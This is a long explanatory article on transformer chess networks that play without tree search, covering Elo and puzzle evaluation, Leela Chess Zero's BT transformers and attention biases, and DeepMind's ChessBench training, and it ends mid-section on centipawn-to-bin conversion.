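# Grandmaster-level chess from transformers that play without search

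## Chess engines, ratings and what playing without search means

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Strong engines have traditionally chosen that move by search, which means exploring a tree of possible continuations (the engine's moves, the opponent's replies, the answers to those) and evaluating many of the resulting positions. Some neural networks now play strong chess without search. The network runs once on the position, or once for each legal move, and the program plays the move that scores best. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes the best-known of these networks. It reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level.

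### Engines that search

A conventional engine such as Stockfish, which is free and open-source, combines a search that generates positions with an evaluation function that assigns each a number. In the simplest scheme, minimax, the engine plays out every line to some depth, evaluates the final positions and works backwards. Each earlier position takes the value of the successor that is best for the side to move. The resulting line of best play for both sides is called the principal variation, and the engine plays the first move of that line.

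A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so three moves by each side make some 700 million lines. Engines therefore prune. If one move safely wins a pawn and another lets the opponent win the queen, the engine can drop the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because none of them could make that move better. This is called alpha-beta pruning, and it doesn't change the result of the minimax calculation. Stockfish also makes riskier cuts based on rules of thumb.

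Chess engines used to evaluate positions with a formula. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish, which added up weighted, handcrafted features such as material, pawn structure, mobility and king safety. The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so a short extra search first played out any pending captures and checks. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) notes that most modern engines keep this scheme but replace the formula with a fast neural network. They still search heavily. Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware, according to the project's release announcement.

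The paper by Silver and colleagues introduced an engine with a different design, DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network has two outputs. The policy gives each move a probability, and the value estimates the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. (People speak of a "policy network" and a "value network" even when, as here, one network produces both.) The two outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, which runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation moves down the tree, favouring moves with a high policy probability, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the engine uses the value to update the averages of the moves along the path. After the last simulation, the engine can play the move with the most visits.

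The policy greatly narrows the tree. AlphaZero searched about 80 thousand positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and did not lose a game in their 100-game match. Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero whose networks learn from games the engine plays against itself. Its value output covers win, draw and loss separately, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*. Lc0 also includes a setting that turns off tree search, listed as "policyhead" in the Leela Chess Zero documentation. With this setting, the program evaluates one position and plays the move with the highest policy value.

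### What happens in one forward pass

The newer networks are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and represents each as a vector, a long list of numbers. Monroe and Chalmers use the 64 squares of the board as tokens, while Ruoss and colleagues use the characters of a standard text description of the position.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes a score for every pair of tokens, turns the scores into weights, and gives each token a weighted sum of information from the others. The layer then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, an output head converts the vectors into move probabilities or an evaluation. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

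Each network has a fixed number of layers, 15 in the largest network of Monroe and Chalmers and 16 in the largest of Ruoss and colleagues. It therefore does the same amount of computation for an obvious recapture as for a deep sacrifice. Stockfish and AlphaZero can use extra time to search a larger tree, but running one of these networks again on the same position produces the same output.

### Three ways to choose a move without a tree

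Ruoss and colleagues describe three rules for turning a network's output into a move. Here, *s* is the position and *a* is a legal move.

Policy-only play is the rule that takes the least computation. The network computes a policy, a probability *P(a | s)* for every move *a* in position *s*, in a single forward pass, and the program plays the move with the highest probability.

Under a second rule, the program plays the legal move with the highest expected win percentage, *Q(s, a)*. It gets this percentage for each move by giving the network the current position together with that move. The input shows the board before the move, so the network has to work out internally what the move changes.

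The remaining rule evaluates positions one move ahead. The program applies each legal move to the board, and the network estimates the value *V(s′)* of the resulting position *s′* for the opponent, who moves next. The program plays the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest value.

The last two rules each need one forward pass per legal move. Assuming 20 legal moves in an average position, Monroe and Chalmers estimate that their largest network needs 12.8 billion arithmetic operations with the policy rule and 256 billion with the value rule. They describe the value rule as "emulating a search of depth 1" and class DeepMind's networks under it, although those networks score moves from the unchanged position. The description is partly fair, since a program that evaluates *s′* has used the rules of chess to generate a future position. But it examines no replies and has no deeper values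 to pass back up. In what follows, "search" means exploring a tree of continuations and evaluating many future positions at play time, so all three rules count as play without search. If generating even one future position counted as search, only the first two rules would qualify.

### Search, look-ahead and heuristics

A chess network that plays without search can still be trained on the results of earlier searches. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish 16 search for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in millions of positions, and trained their transformers to predict the resulting evaluations. Training a network to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower system is called distillation. AlphaZero's policy likewise learns to match the move probabilities that its own tree search produces. The Stockfish project has also used distillation, training the evaluation network of Stockfish 19, released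 in 2026, on positions that a strong Leela network had rescored.

The network may apply those lessons through heuristics, which are learned patterns that suggest a move from features of the position without working through the move's consequences. It may also look ahead, which means computing information about future moves or positions and using it. A tree search is one way to look ahead, but a network might also do it within a forward pass, with early layers computing a likely reply and later layers using that reply to choose the move.

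Playing strength alone cannot show whether a network that plays without search is looking ahead. When a king is shut in behind its own pawns and a rook can give check on the back rank, a network could favour the check because this arrangement of king, pawns and open file often went with a winning move in training. It could also choose the check by representing the piece that will block it and the capture that follows. Ruoss and colleagues allow for both explanations. They write that their policy cannot explicitly plan ahead and so depends on good value estimates, but they also suggest that transformers may learn to spread an iterative computation, of the kind that search involves, across their layers. Distinguishing the two explanations requires experiments on a network's internals. Any look-ahead found there would still have to fit into a fixed number of layers, a limit that tree search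 does not have.

### Elo ratings and rating pools

Most claims about how strong these networks are come as Elo ratings. An Elo rating is a number whose differences predict scores, with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where *d* is the opponent's rating minus the player's. A player rated 2242 who meets one rated 2500 has a deficit of 258 points. Dividing by 400 gives 0.645; 10 to that power is about 4.42; and 1/5.42 is about 0.18. The weaker player should take some 18% of the points, which over 100 games could mean 18 wins and 82 losses, or 36 draws and 64 losses.

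The International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses a table instead of this formula. In its title regulations (FIDE, 2023), a deficit of 262 points corresponds to 18% and a deficit of 251 points to 19%, which agrees with the example. FIDE (2003) derived its curve from the normal distribution, and the two methods diverge only at large rating differences. For example, a lead of 677 points corresponds to 99% in the table and 98% by the formula.

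Ratings give a first idea of how much search adds. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between engines, AlphaZero's policy network alone was rated 1777, its value network alone 1992, and the full engine, with 400 MCTS simulations per move, 2470. By the Elo formula, the policy network would score about 22% of the points against the value network, and the value network about 6% against the full engine.

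The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 300 points to every player's rating would change no prediction, so a rating has meaning only within the pool of players in which it arose. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point for their tournament, and they set it so that their largest network kept its rating of 2299 against bots on Lichess. A different zero point would also have changed AlphaZero's rating of 2470.

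Three rating pools matter for these networks, and there is no fixed conversion between them. Lichess blitz ratings come from games of a few minutes each, mostly between amateurs playing online. They are calculated with a related system, Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Engine tournament ratings come from programs playing other programs. These lists often place Stockfish above 3500, but the commercial site World Chess cautions that this figure is not directly comparable with human tournament ratings. Silver and colleagues add that the many draws in high-level chess tend to compress the scale. When two engines draw nearly every game, their ratings stay close together even if one of them never loses to the other. Over-the-board ratings come from people playing slow games in person. A network can be relatively stronger in one of these settings than in another, for instance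 because humans short of time miss mistakes that an engine would exploit.

### What the grandmaster title requires

FIDE awards the grandmaster title for life, for over-the-board chess at standard time controls. To earn it, a player usually must have reached a FIDE rating of 2500 at some time and achieved "norms", which are tournament results of grandmaster standard, covering at least 27 games in total. A norm requires a performance rating of at least 2600 against opponents whose ratings average at least 2380. At least a third of those opponents, and no fewer than three, must be grandmasters. Seven points from nine games is just enough against a field averaging exactly 2380. Players can also earn the title directly at a few championships.

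FIDE regulations require norm games to give each player at least two hours for sixty moves, whereas a blitz player has a few minutes for the whole game. In January 2026 FIDE relaxed this requirement for certain approved events, which may now give each player 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, but only one norm from such an event may count towards a title. Lichess blitz meets none of these conditions, whatever the player's rating. "Grandmaster level" therefore refers only to playing strength, and how good the comparison is depends on who the opponents were and how fast they had to play.

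### Puzzles as a test

Puzzles test a player without an opponent. A chess puzzle is a position with a known solution. The usual measure is puzzle accuracy, the share of test puzzles in which the player finds every move of the solution. The Lichess database held 6,057,356 puzzles at the end of July 2026. To make them, Lichess went through 600 million analysed games and had Stockfish re-examine interesting positions, at 40 million search nodes each. Puzzles also have ratings, because every attempt counts as a rated game between the person and the puzzle. A puzzle's rating therefore reflects how hard Lichess users find it, which may differ from how hard it is for a network.

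Every move the solver has to find is an "only move", meaning that any other would make the position considerably worse, except in mate in one, where any checkmate counts. Without this rule, a puzzle would have no single correct answer. In most puzzles the only move wins, often by punishing a blunder, though Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!* mentions a category in which the solver must find the one path to an even position. Puzzles therefore differ from ordinary chess, where several moves are often about equally good and nothing signals that a tactic is available. A network that is good at finding forcing moves can do better on puzzles than its games would suggest.

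About two thirds of the puzzles need no more than two moves, by the counts in Lichess' *Puzzle Themes*. One example from the database, rated 1760, begins when Black's king moves from e8 to d7. White must give check by moving the bishop to e6, the king retreats to d8, and the queen mates on f8. In a test, the opponent's reply comes from the stored solution, and the network then starts from scratch on the new position. It could play the bishop check because such checks tend to be good, without computing anything about the mate, and then find the mate in one. A solved puzzle is therefore weak evidence of look-ahead, although the known continuation gives researchers something definite to look for inside the network.

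Puzzle accuracy is also not a reliable measure of strength over a whole game. On the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used, their largest transformer solved 95.4% and AlphaZero with its tree search solved 95.6%. In their tournament, the transformer finished 171 Elo points below AlphaZero. Under the Elo formula, that gap means the transformer should score about 27% of the points in games between them.

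## Leela Chess Zero's networks and their play without search, 2017 to 2026

Leela Chess Zero took its training method from AlphaZero, and this method largely explains how a network can play well without search. During training, the network guides a search, which usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The network is then trained to favor those moves, and the cycle repeats with the improved network.

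### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero starts with random parameters and no chess knowledge beyond the rules. It plays games against itself, and before every move it runs an MCTS of 800 simulations, which took about 40 milliseconds on DeepMind's hardware. During training it picks its move at random in proportion to the visit counts, so a move with 400 of the 800 visits has a 50% chance of being played. The program also mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities for the current position. Otherwise a move that started with almost no probability would get almost no visits, and the network would have little chance to learn that it was good.

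When a game ends, the program records the result *z* as +1, 0 or −1. Every position from the game then becomes a training example with two targets: the result, and the share of visits π(*a*) that the search gave to each move *a*. Silver and colleagues combine the two in a single loss, a number that training reduces by adjusting the network's parameters θ:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²

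Here *v* is the network's value for the position and *p*(*a*) is its probability for each move. The squared error pulls the value towards the result of the game. The middle sum, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's visit shares. The last term penalizes large parameters.

The value target is crude because every position in which the eventual winner was to move gets +1, even if that player was losing before the opponent blundered. Over many games such errors tend to average out, and the network learns how positions of a given kind usually end. AlphaZero generated 44 million training games in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's TPU chips, and its rating passed Stockfish's after four hours. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost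 6 in a longer, 1,000-game match against Stockfish.

### How the search divides its visits

On its way down the tree, each simulation follows the move with the highest score at every position. The documentation of Leela Chess Zero gives the formula for this score, known as PUCT:

PUCT(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N*total / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average value of all the positions the search has evaluated after move *a*. *P*(*a*) is the move's probability from the policy network, *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to the move, *N*total is the number of visits to the position before it, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The search may therefore visit a move because its average value is high, or because the policy network gives it a high probability and the search has not examined it much. As *N*(*a*) grows, the probability matters less and the choice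 depends mainly on the average value. For a move without any visits, AlphaZero sets *Q* to 0, the value of a draw. Leela instead starts from the value of the parent position and subtracts an amount that grows as the search works through the more probable moves.

The table shows the search of an invented position after 100 visits and after 800. The position has three sensible moves, A, B and C, and *c* is set to 2.

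| Move | Policy *P* | Visits after 100 | Average value *Q* after 100 | PUCT score after 100 | Visits after 800 | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 120 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.25 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 640 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.15 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.17 | 40 | 0.05 |

After 100 visits, the exploration term for A is 2 × 0.60 × 10 / 71, or 0.17, which brings its score to 0.22. B has the highest score, so it gets the next visit. If further simulations then find a reply to A that wins a piece, A's average value drops and nearly all the remaining visits go to B. Dividing the final visit counts by 800 gives a training target of 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05.

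The policy network had given A a probability of 0.60, so its cross-entropy against this target is 1.28. A perfect match would give 0.61. Training therefore raises the probability of B and lowers those of the other two moves.

### What the policy inherits from the search

In the example, the search had to reach positions several moves later to find that A loses a piece, so the training target gives A a low probability. After training on enough similar positions, the network may give B a high probability in a single forward pass, without search. The next search then starts from a better policy, needs fewer visits to reject A, and can use the remaining visits to explore deeper lines. Repeating this cycle over millions of games lets the policy learn conclusions that no single search of 800 simulations could have reached with a randomly initialized network.

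The target contains no variations, though, so the network never receives the reply that refutes A. It can match the target's numbers by using a heuristic about loose pieces or by computing something like the refutation internally, and the loss is the same either way.

Some of what the policy learns reflects how the search works more than which moves are good. In the example, the PUCT scores are roughly equal after 800 visits if the average values are about −0.16 for A and −0.09 for C. C is then the better of the two, but A has three times as many visits because the old policy preferred it. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) explains that PUCT keeps returning to every move with an appreciable prior probability until its visit count catches up. The network then learns to copy this spread, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes giving almost no probability to a move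 with many visits. The paper writes the target more generally as proportional to *N*(*a*)^(1/τ), where a temperature τ below 1 sharpens it. With τ = 0.5, the target for B in the example would rise from 0.80 to 0.96.

A broad policy is useful for guiding a search, which can check several candidates. Policy-only play uses only the top move, and Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search is poor training for it. The search's visit counts are only a noisy proxy for the move that gives the best chances to a player who won't search on later moves either. For example, a sacrifice that is right for a player who can calculate the follow-up may be wrong for one who can't. The training games also come from players that search, while a weaker player without search gets into different kinds of difficult positions. Miłosz and colleagues then trained a Leela network further on games that it played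 without search.

### Why Leela moved away from convolutions

AlphaZero's network was convolutional, and so were Leela's for years. A convolutional network keeps a list of numbers for each square. Each layer updates a square's list using that list and those of the neighbouring squares, with the same weights all over the board. DeepMind had developed the design for Go, where the rules are the same everywhere and depend on adjacent points. Silver and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that chess was arguably a worse fit, because how a pawn moves depends on its rank and a queen can give checkmate from the other side of the board.

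Leela's convolutional networks often missed ideas involving distant squares. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) connects this weakness with the number of layers it takes for information to cross the board. Each convolutional layer carries information only one square further, so information about a bishop on a1 needs at least seven layers to reach a king on h8. A deep network has more than seven layers, but the earlier ones can't use the information at h8 because it hasn't arrived yet. In a transformer, h8 can draw on a1 directly in the first layer.

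In Leela's transformers, each of the 64 square tokens starts as a list of 112 numbers. Twelve record the piece, if any, on that square, and another 84 do the same for the seven previous positions. The rest encode information such as castling rights, repetitions and the fifty-move count. The program flips the board according to the side to move, so the input always shows the position from that player's side.

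DeepMind's 2024 transformers also have a token for each square, but the squares are arranged in a line as part of a 77-token text description of the position. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) argue that this arrangement obscures the geometry of the board. The transformers' position encoding weakens attention between tokens that are far apart in the line. The squares a8 and h1 are the first and last of the 64 squares in the line, although a bishop can go between them in one move.

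### From BT1 to BT4

Leela's first transformer, BT1, roughly equalled T78, the project's strongest convolutional network, with less than half the parameters and computation. Three more transformers followed in the next eighteen months. The ratings below are for policy-only play, relative to T78, and come from an Lc0 comparison that also included DeepMind's largest network.

| Network | Date | Parameters | Operations per position | Layers | Heads per layer | Elo against T78 |
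|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | December 2021 | 194.5 million | 12.5 billion | – | – | 0 |
| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 million | 5.6 billion | 12 | 8 | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 million | 4.0 billion | 15 | 12 | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 million | 4.2 billion | 15 | 24 | +179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 million | 7.6 billion | 15 | 32 | +270 |

Elsewhere in the same account, the developers put BT4's lead over T78 at "nearly 300" points. Size explains only part of this progress. BT2 gained 110 points over BT1 while using 30% less computation per position. Its main new feature was an attention module named smolgen, though it also had more layers and heads. BT3 added more heads and a new input stage that gives each square information about the whole board before the first attention layer. BT4 kept that design, nearly doubled the size, and gained another 91 points.

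### How smolgen and Geometric Attention Bias work

An ordinary attention head gets its score for a pair of squares *i* and *j* by multiplying two vectors, a query **q** for the square that receives information and a key **k** for the square that supplies it. This works well for picking out content, such as an enemy rook, and less well for relations such as "on the same diagonal". The Leela developers therefore added a term *b* for the relation between the two squares:

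score(*i*, *j*) = **q***i* · **k***j* / √*d* + *b*(*i*, *j*)

where *d* is the length of the vectors. In their first version *b* was a learned number for each pair of squares in each head, the same in every position. Even this made a network play as if it were 50% larger, by their estimate.

Fixed values of *b* can't reflect the placement of the pawns. When pawns block the centre, a bishop on one side of the board has little effect on the other side, but it may have a large effect once they are gone. Smolgen lets *b* change with the position. It reduces each square's vector to 32 numbers, joins the results for all 64 squares into a list of 2,048, and compresses that into a summary of 256. From the summary it computes 256 weights for each head, which it uses to mix 256 learned patterns. Each pattern contains a score for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, and the head adds the mixture to its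 ordinary scores. Every layer uses the same patterns, which keeps the number of parameters down. The developers estimated that smolgen improved the network as much as a further 50% increase in size would, while reducing its speed by 10%.

Monroe and colleagues present essentially the same mechanism in 2026 under the name Geometric Attention Bias (GAB). They trained small networks that differed mainly in how they represented position, which made for a cleaner test than the BT series allowed. The network with GAB rated 83 Elo points above one with a simple learned marker for each square, and 43 points above one whose *b* depended only on the horizontal and vertical distance between squares. The GAB network was slightly larger than the other two, but a smaller version with 2.5 million parameters matched the 3.7-million-parameter network with simple markers.

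Of the two parts of the attention score, GAB mostly supplies the geometry seen from each square, while the vector comparison picks out which pieces matter in the current position. Monroe and colleagues examined both parts in Maia-3, a network of the same design that predicts human moves, using 30,000 positions. For a given square, the GAB scores were similar from one position to another, with an average correlation of 0.77, but within a position the scores for different squares were almost unrelated. The vector comparison showed the reverse, with a correlation of 0.23 between positions and 0.82 between squares in the same position. In one example, for a white rook on c1, the comparison highlights several important pieces, GAB highlights the squares a rook's move away, and the sum of the two points to a pinned black knight on c5.

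Most attention heads in BT4 correspond to the movement of a particular piece. Some appear to track which enemy pieces can move to a given square. In one position shown by the Lc0 developers, one of these heads wrongly treats a black knight on d4 as able to reach f6, which is a bishop's move away. Another black knight and a black bishop can reach f6. The developers suspect that the head picks out any black knight or bishop that is a knight's, bishop's or rook's move from the square, without checking that the piece can make that move. If they are right, BT4 relies on a heuristic that is usually correct, even for something as basic as how the pieces move.

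### From square vectors to a move

AlphaZero's policy scored 4,672 combinations of a starting square and a type of movement, such as "three squares north-east". Chessformer models, including BT4, instead score pairs of squares, much as an attention head does. After the last layer, they compute a query vector for each square as the start of a move and a key vector for each square as the destination. The dot products of these vectors form a 64 × 64 grid of scores. For example, the score for moving a knight from g1 to f3 is the dot product of the query for g1 and the key for f3.

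This grid represents castling as a two-square king move and en passant as an ordinary diagonal pawn move. Promotions need an extra adjustment because a pawn that moves from e7 to e8 can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight. The program then removes illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. Policy-only play therefore depends on separate code to apply the rules, but that code checks only the moves available in the current position.

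### Strength without search

The main published figures for BT4 come from Monroe and colleagues, who call the network Leela-CF. Miłosz and colleagues identify it as a BT4 checkpoint released by the Leela project. According to *Chessformer*, its training games came from an April 2024 run in which a transformer of about 100 million parameters searched 600 nodes per move. Those games are later than the BT4 figures in the table above, so the network in the 2026 tests is presumably a further-trained version. The researchers trained it on the visit counts and results from a fixed set of existing games, rather than games it played itself, which is a form of distillation from search. It became stronger than the network that generated the games. In early experiments, games from convolutional networks and from transformers produced students of almost the same strength, which suggested to Monroe and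 colleagues that the searching player's strength matters far more than its type of network.

To rate the programs, Monroe and colleagues had each pair play 200 games and fixed the scale by giving DeepMind's largest network its earlier rating of 2299. They also tested all the programs on the 10,000 puzzles of Ruoss and colleagues. The convolutional network below matches T78 in size and computation.

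| Network and rule | Elo | Puzzle accuracy | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT4, policy | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| BT4, value | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Leela convolutional, policy | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Leela convolutional, value | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| DeepMind, 9 million parameters | 2044 ± 42 | 86.2% | 14.2 billion |
| DeepMind, 136 million parameters | 2257 ± 36 | 92.7% | 215 billion |
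| DeepMind, 270 million parameters | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

BT4's policy is rated 278 Elo points above the convolutional policy, in line with Lc0's own estimate, which gives it an expected score of about 83% against that network. It is rated 75 points above DeepMind's largest network, for an expected score of about 61%.

BT4 achieves this with 191 million parameters, compared with 270 million for DeepMind's network, and about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. Most of the difference in computation comes from the rule for choosing a move, since BT4's policy needs one run of the network and DeepMind's rule needs about 20. A single run of DeepMind's network takes about 2.8 times as much computation as a run of BT4. BT4's value rule also needs about 20 runs, so it allows a comparison on equal terms, and with that rule BT4's lead over DeepMind's network grows to 167 points.

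The networks rank differently on puzzles than in games. BT4's policy solved slightly fewer puzzles than DeepMind's largest network, within the margin of error, although it did better in games. The convolutional policy solved fewer than DeepMind's smallest network but was rated a little higher. Miłosz and colleagues later tested BT4 on a larger sample of 100,000 puzzles, and it solved 93.85%. Easy puzzles raise that figure a lot, and BT4 solved 60% of puzzles rated 2400 or more. It found 99.9% of mates in one but only 58% of mates in five. When its first choice was wrong, its second choice was correct in 71% of cases, which is consistent with the breadth the policy inherits from the search.

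The rating of 2374 is relative to this pool of engines and does not estimate how BT4 would score against people. Miłosz and colleagues say that such networks play at up to human master strength. They avoid the word "grandmaster", noting that nobody has tested the networks at classical time controls.

The gap between the old and new networks narrows with search. Monroe and colleagues played 2,000 games at each of three time limits between two versions of the Leela engine, one with BT4 and one with the convolutional network. The BT4 version was 105 to 112 Elo points stronger, compared with 278 for the policies alone. The comparison is rough because the two Elo scales come from different tournaments, but the gap probably narrows because search corrects some of the weaker policy's mistakes. About 110 points is still a large gain for a top engine. The Stockfish project measured a gain of 46 points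 between its versions 16 and 17, after 14 months of work. Leela with networks of the new design also won several online tournaments that included Stockfish, and beat it in the final of one of them, the TCEC Cup 11.

### A fortress, a trapped rook and a king walk

Monroe and Chalmers offer three positions as evidence that their network, CF-240M, has a humanlike grasp of strategy. It has 243 million parameters and is related to BT4, but it represents relations between squares differently. They rated its policy-only play at 2347 ± 10 in their own tests.

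The first position comes from a game in which Leela, using another transformer with search, held a draw against Stockfish from a lost position. Leela built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the opponent can't break through despite a large advantage. CF-240M gives 92.8% to Kg7, the only move that draws, and puts the chance of a draw at 76.3%. Stockfish evaluated the position at +7 in its own favour even after searching 11 billion nodes. Its evaluation stayed above +3, which corresponds to a winning chance of more than 99%, for over 100 moves.

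The training loop suggests how a network could do better than Stockfish here. The attacker keeps its advantage in every line Stockfish examines, and none is long enough to show that the attack can never make progress. The value network learns from the final results of whole games, however long they last. If similar fortresses led to draws in Leela's self-play games, the network would have learned to predict a draw.

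A single fortress can show that the network recognises at least one position that a very large search misjudges, but not how reliably it recognises such positions, particularly as Monroe and Chalmers took this one from a game in which Leela had already done well. They don't report how often the network predicts a draw in fortresses that collapse. Measuring that would take a collection of sound and unsound fortresses, selected without looking at the network's evaluations.

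In the trapped-rook position, Black can push a pawn to b4 and shut in White's rook on b3. CF-240M makes this its first choice, with a probability of 37%, and estimates that Black has a 40.3% chance of winning and a 5.6% chance of losing. Leela played the move in the actual game and won, while Stockfish's evaluation turned against it only several moves later. As a control, Monroe and Chalmers removed White's pawn from b2, which spoils the trap. The probability of b4 fell to 4.76%, a rook move became the first choice, and Black's estimated chance of winning fell to 17.1%, even though White had one pawn fewer.

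The network's choice therefore depended on a detail that makes the trap work, not simply on a general preference for that pawn move or a count of the pieces. Either an internal calculation of the rook's escape squares and Black's next moves or a heuristic for recognising a rook with no way out could produce the same change. The control also covers only one alteration to one position, and removing a pawn changes other things besides the trap.

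The last example is a well-known game between the grandmasters Nigel Short and Jan Timman. Short, as White, marched his king up the board to join the attack, playing Kh2, Kg3, Kf4 and Kg5 on successive turns. CF-240M picks the right move on each turn, and Monroe and Chalmers suggest that its understanding extends to long-term planning. It is unlikely to have memorised the game, since its training data came from self-play. But the network chose each move in a separate forward pass. Its input includes the previous seven positions, but none of its computation carries over from one turn to the next. If it planned to bring the king to g5, it had to work out that plan again on each turn. It could also have chosen the same four moves without a plan, if each one scored best on its own merits.

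## DeepMind trains a transformer on Stockfish's evaluations, 2024

Leela's networks learn from a search that they guide themselves. Ruoss and colleagues instead trained theirs on Stockfish 16's evaluations of positions from human games. Their main aim was to find out how closely a network with a fixed number of layers can approximate a complicated search algorithm, not to build the strongest possible player. The "amortized planning" in their title means that Stockfish does an enormous amount of searching once, before training, and the network then reuses the results in every game without searching.

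The paper came out on 7 February 2024, and a revised version followed in October for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The revision changed the loss function and some of the comparisons, so a few figures differ between the two versions.

### How ChessBench was made

The dataset, ChessBench, takes positions from 10 million Lichess games. The training labels do not depend on which move the player chose next or who won. After removing duplicates, Ruoss and colleagues had 530,310,443 positions, or about 53 per game.

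Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each position as a whole and another 50 milliseconds on each legal move. This produced 15,316,914,724 move evaluations, which take up 1.2 terabytes. One copy of Stockfish would have needed roughly 8,680 days, or almost 24 years, to make them all.

These figures imply an average of about 29 legal moves per position. Monroe and colleagues assumed 20 when they estimated that DeepMind's largest network needs 427 billion operations to choose a move. With 29 moves, the estimate rises to about 620 billion.

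The labels are approximations too. Stockfish had only 50 milliseconds to evaluate each move, whether it was a routine recapture or an unclear sacrifice. Stockfish also keeps intermediate results in a cache, which Ruoss and colleagues did not clear between the moves of a position. As a result, the moves it examined first have slightly less accurate evaluations than those it examined later.

Ruoss and colleagues released the data, the code and the trained networks, and other researchers have since used ChessBench. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), for example, describes a network of about 270 million parameters trained to predict Stockfish's best move on most of the same positions.

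### The input and the three networks

The network reads the position as a line of text in a standard chess notation called FEN. Normally FEN abbreviates a run of empty squares to a number, but Ruoss and colleagues wrote a dot for each empty square, so the board always takes up 64 characters. Another 13 characters give the side to move, the castling rights, any square where an en passant capture is possible, and two move counters. Each of the 77 characters is a token. When the network evaluates a move, it also receives a token for that move, one of 1,968 possible in chess.

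Apart from the counters, the input contains no history, so DeepMind's networks, unlike Leela's, cannot tell whether a position has occurred before.

Ruoss and colleagues trained three main networks, each with eight attention heads per layer:

| Parameters | Layers | Length of each token's vector |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 8 | 256 |
| 136 million | 8 | 1,024 |
| 270 million | 16 | 1,024 |

The design comes from language models, but here every token can draw on every other, so the first square in the line can use information about the last. A language model usually lets each token draw only on earlier tokens, because it has to predict what comes next. According to the appendix to the first version, training ran for 20 million steps of 4,096 examples each, or 5.35 passes through the move evaluations. Each network trained on 128 of Google's TPU chips.

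### Three training targets

Ruoss and colleagues compared three kinds of Stockfish output that a network could learn to predict. Each kind goes with one of the three rules for choosing a move without a search tree.

The main networks learn **move values**. The label is *Q*SF(*s*, *a*), Stockfish's estimate of the player's chance of winning after move *a* in position *s*. The network does not output a single number. It divides the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and gives each bin *k* a probability *p*k. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between these probabilities and a target distribution *q*k, which is centred on Stockfish's estimate:

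loss = − Σ *q*k log *p*k(*s*, *a*)

To get a single value for each move, the program averages the bins according to their probabilities. With *z*k as the centre of bin *k*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *z*k *p*k(*s*, *a*), and the program plays the *a* that maximizes *Q*(*s*, *a*)

A network can also learn **position values**. The label is then *V*SF(*s*), the winning chance of the side to move, and the loss has the same form without the move:

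loss = − Σ *q*k log *p*k(*s*)

The program plays the move that minimizes *V*(*s*′), the opponent's winning chance in the resulting position *s*′. Ruoss and colleagues concede that this could count as a one-step search, and they claim to play without search only for the other two targets.

With the **best move** as the target, the network learns to give a high probability to the move that Stockfish rated highest, *a*SF:

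loss = − log *P*(*a*SF | *s*), and the program plays the *a* that maximizes *P*(*a* | *s*)

Researchers also call this method behavioral cloning.

The targets provide different amounts of information. Suppose a position has three legal moves, with winning chances of 62%, 60% and 15%. Training on move values yields three examples, one for each move. Training on the position value yields one example, labeled about 62%. Training on the best move also yields one example, labeled with only the first move, so the network never learns from this position that the second move is nearly as good or that the third is a blunder.

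### From centipawns to 128 bins

Stockfish reports its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues convert them into winning chances with a formula that Lichess also uses in its game analysis, where *c* is the evaluation in centipawns:

winning chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 *c*))

An advantage of one pawn is +100 centipawns, which makes the exponent −0.368. Since e^(−0.368) is about 0.692, the winning chance is 1/1.692, or 59.1%. Each of the 128 bins covers 0.78 percentage points. Multiplying 0.591 by 128 gives 75.65, so the evaluation falls in the 76th bin.

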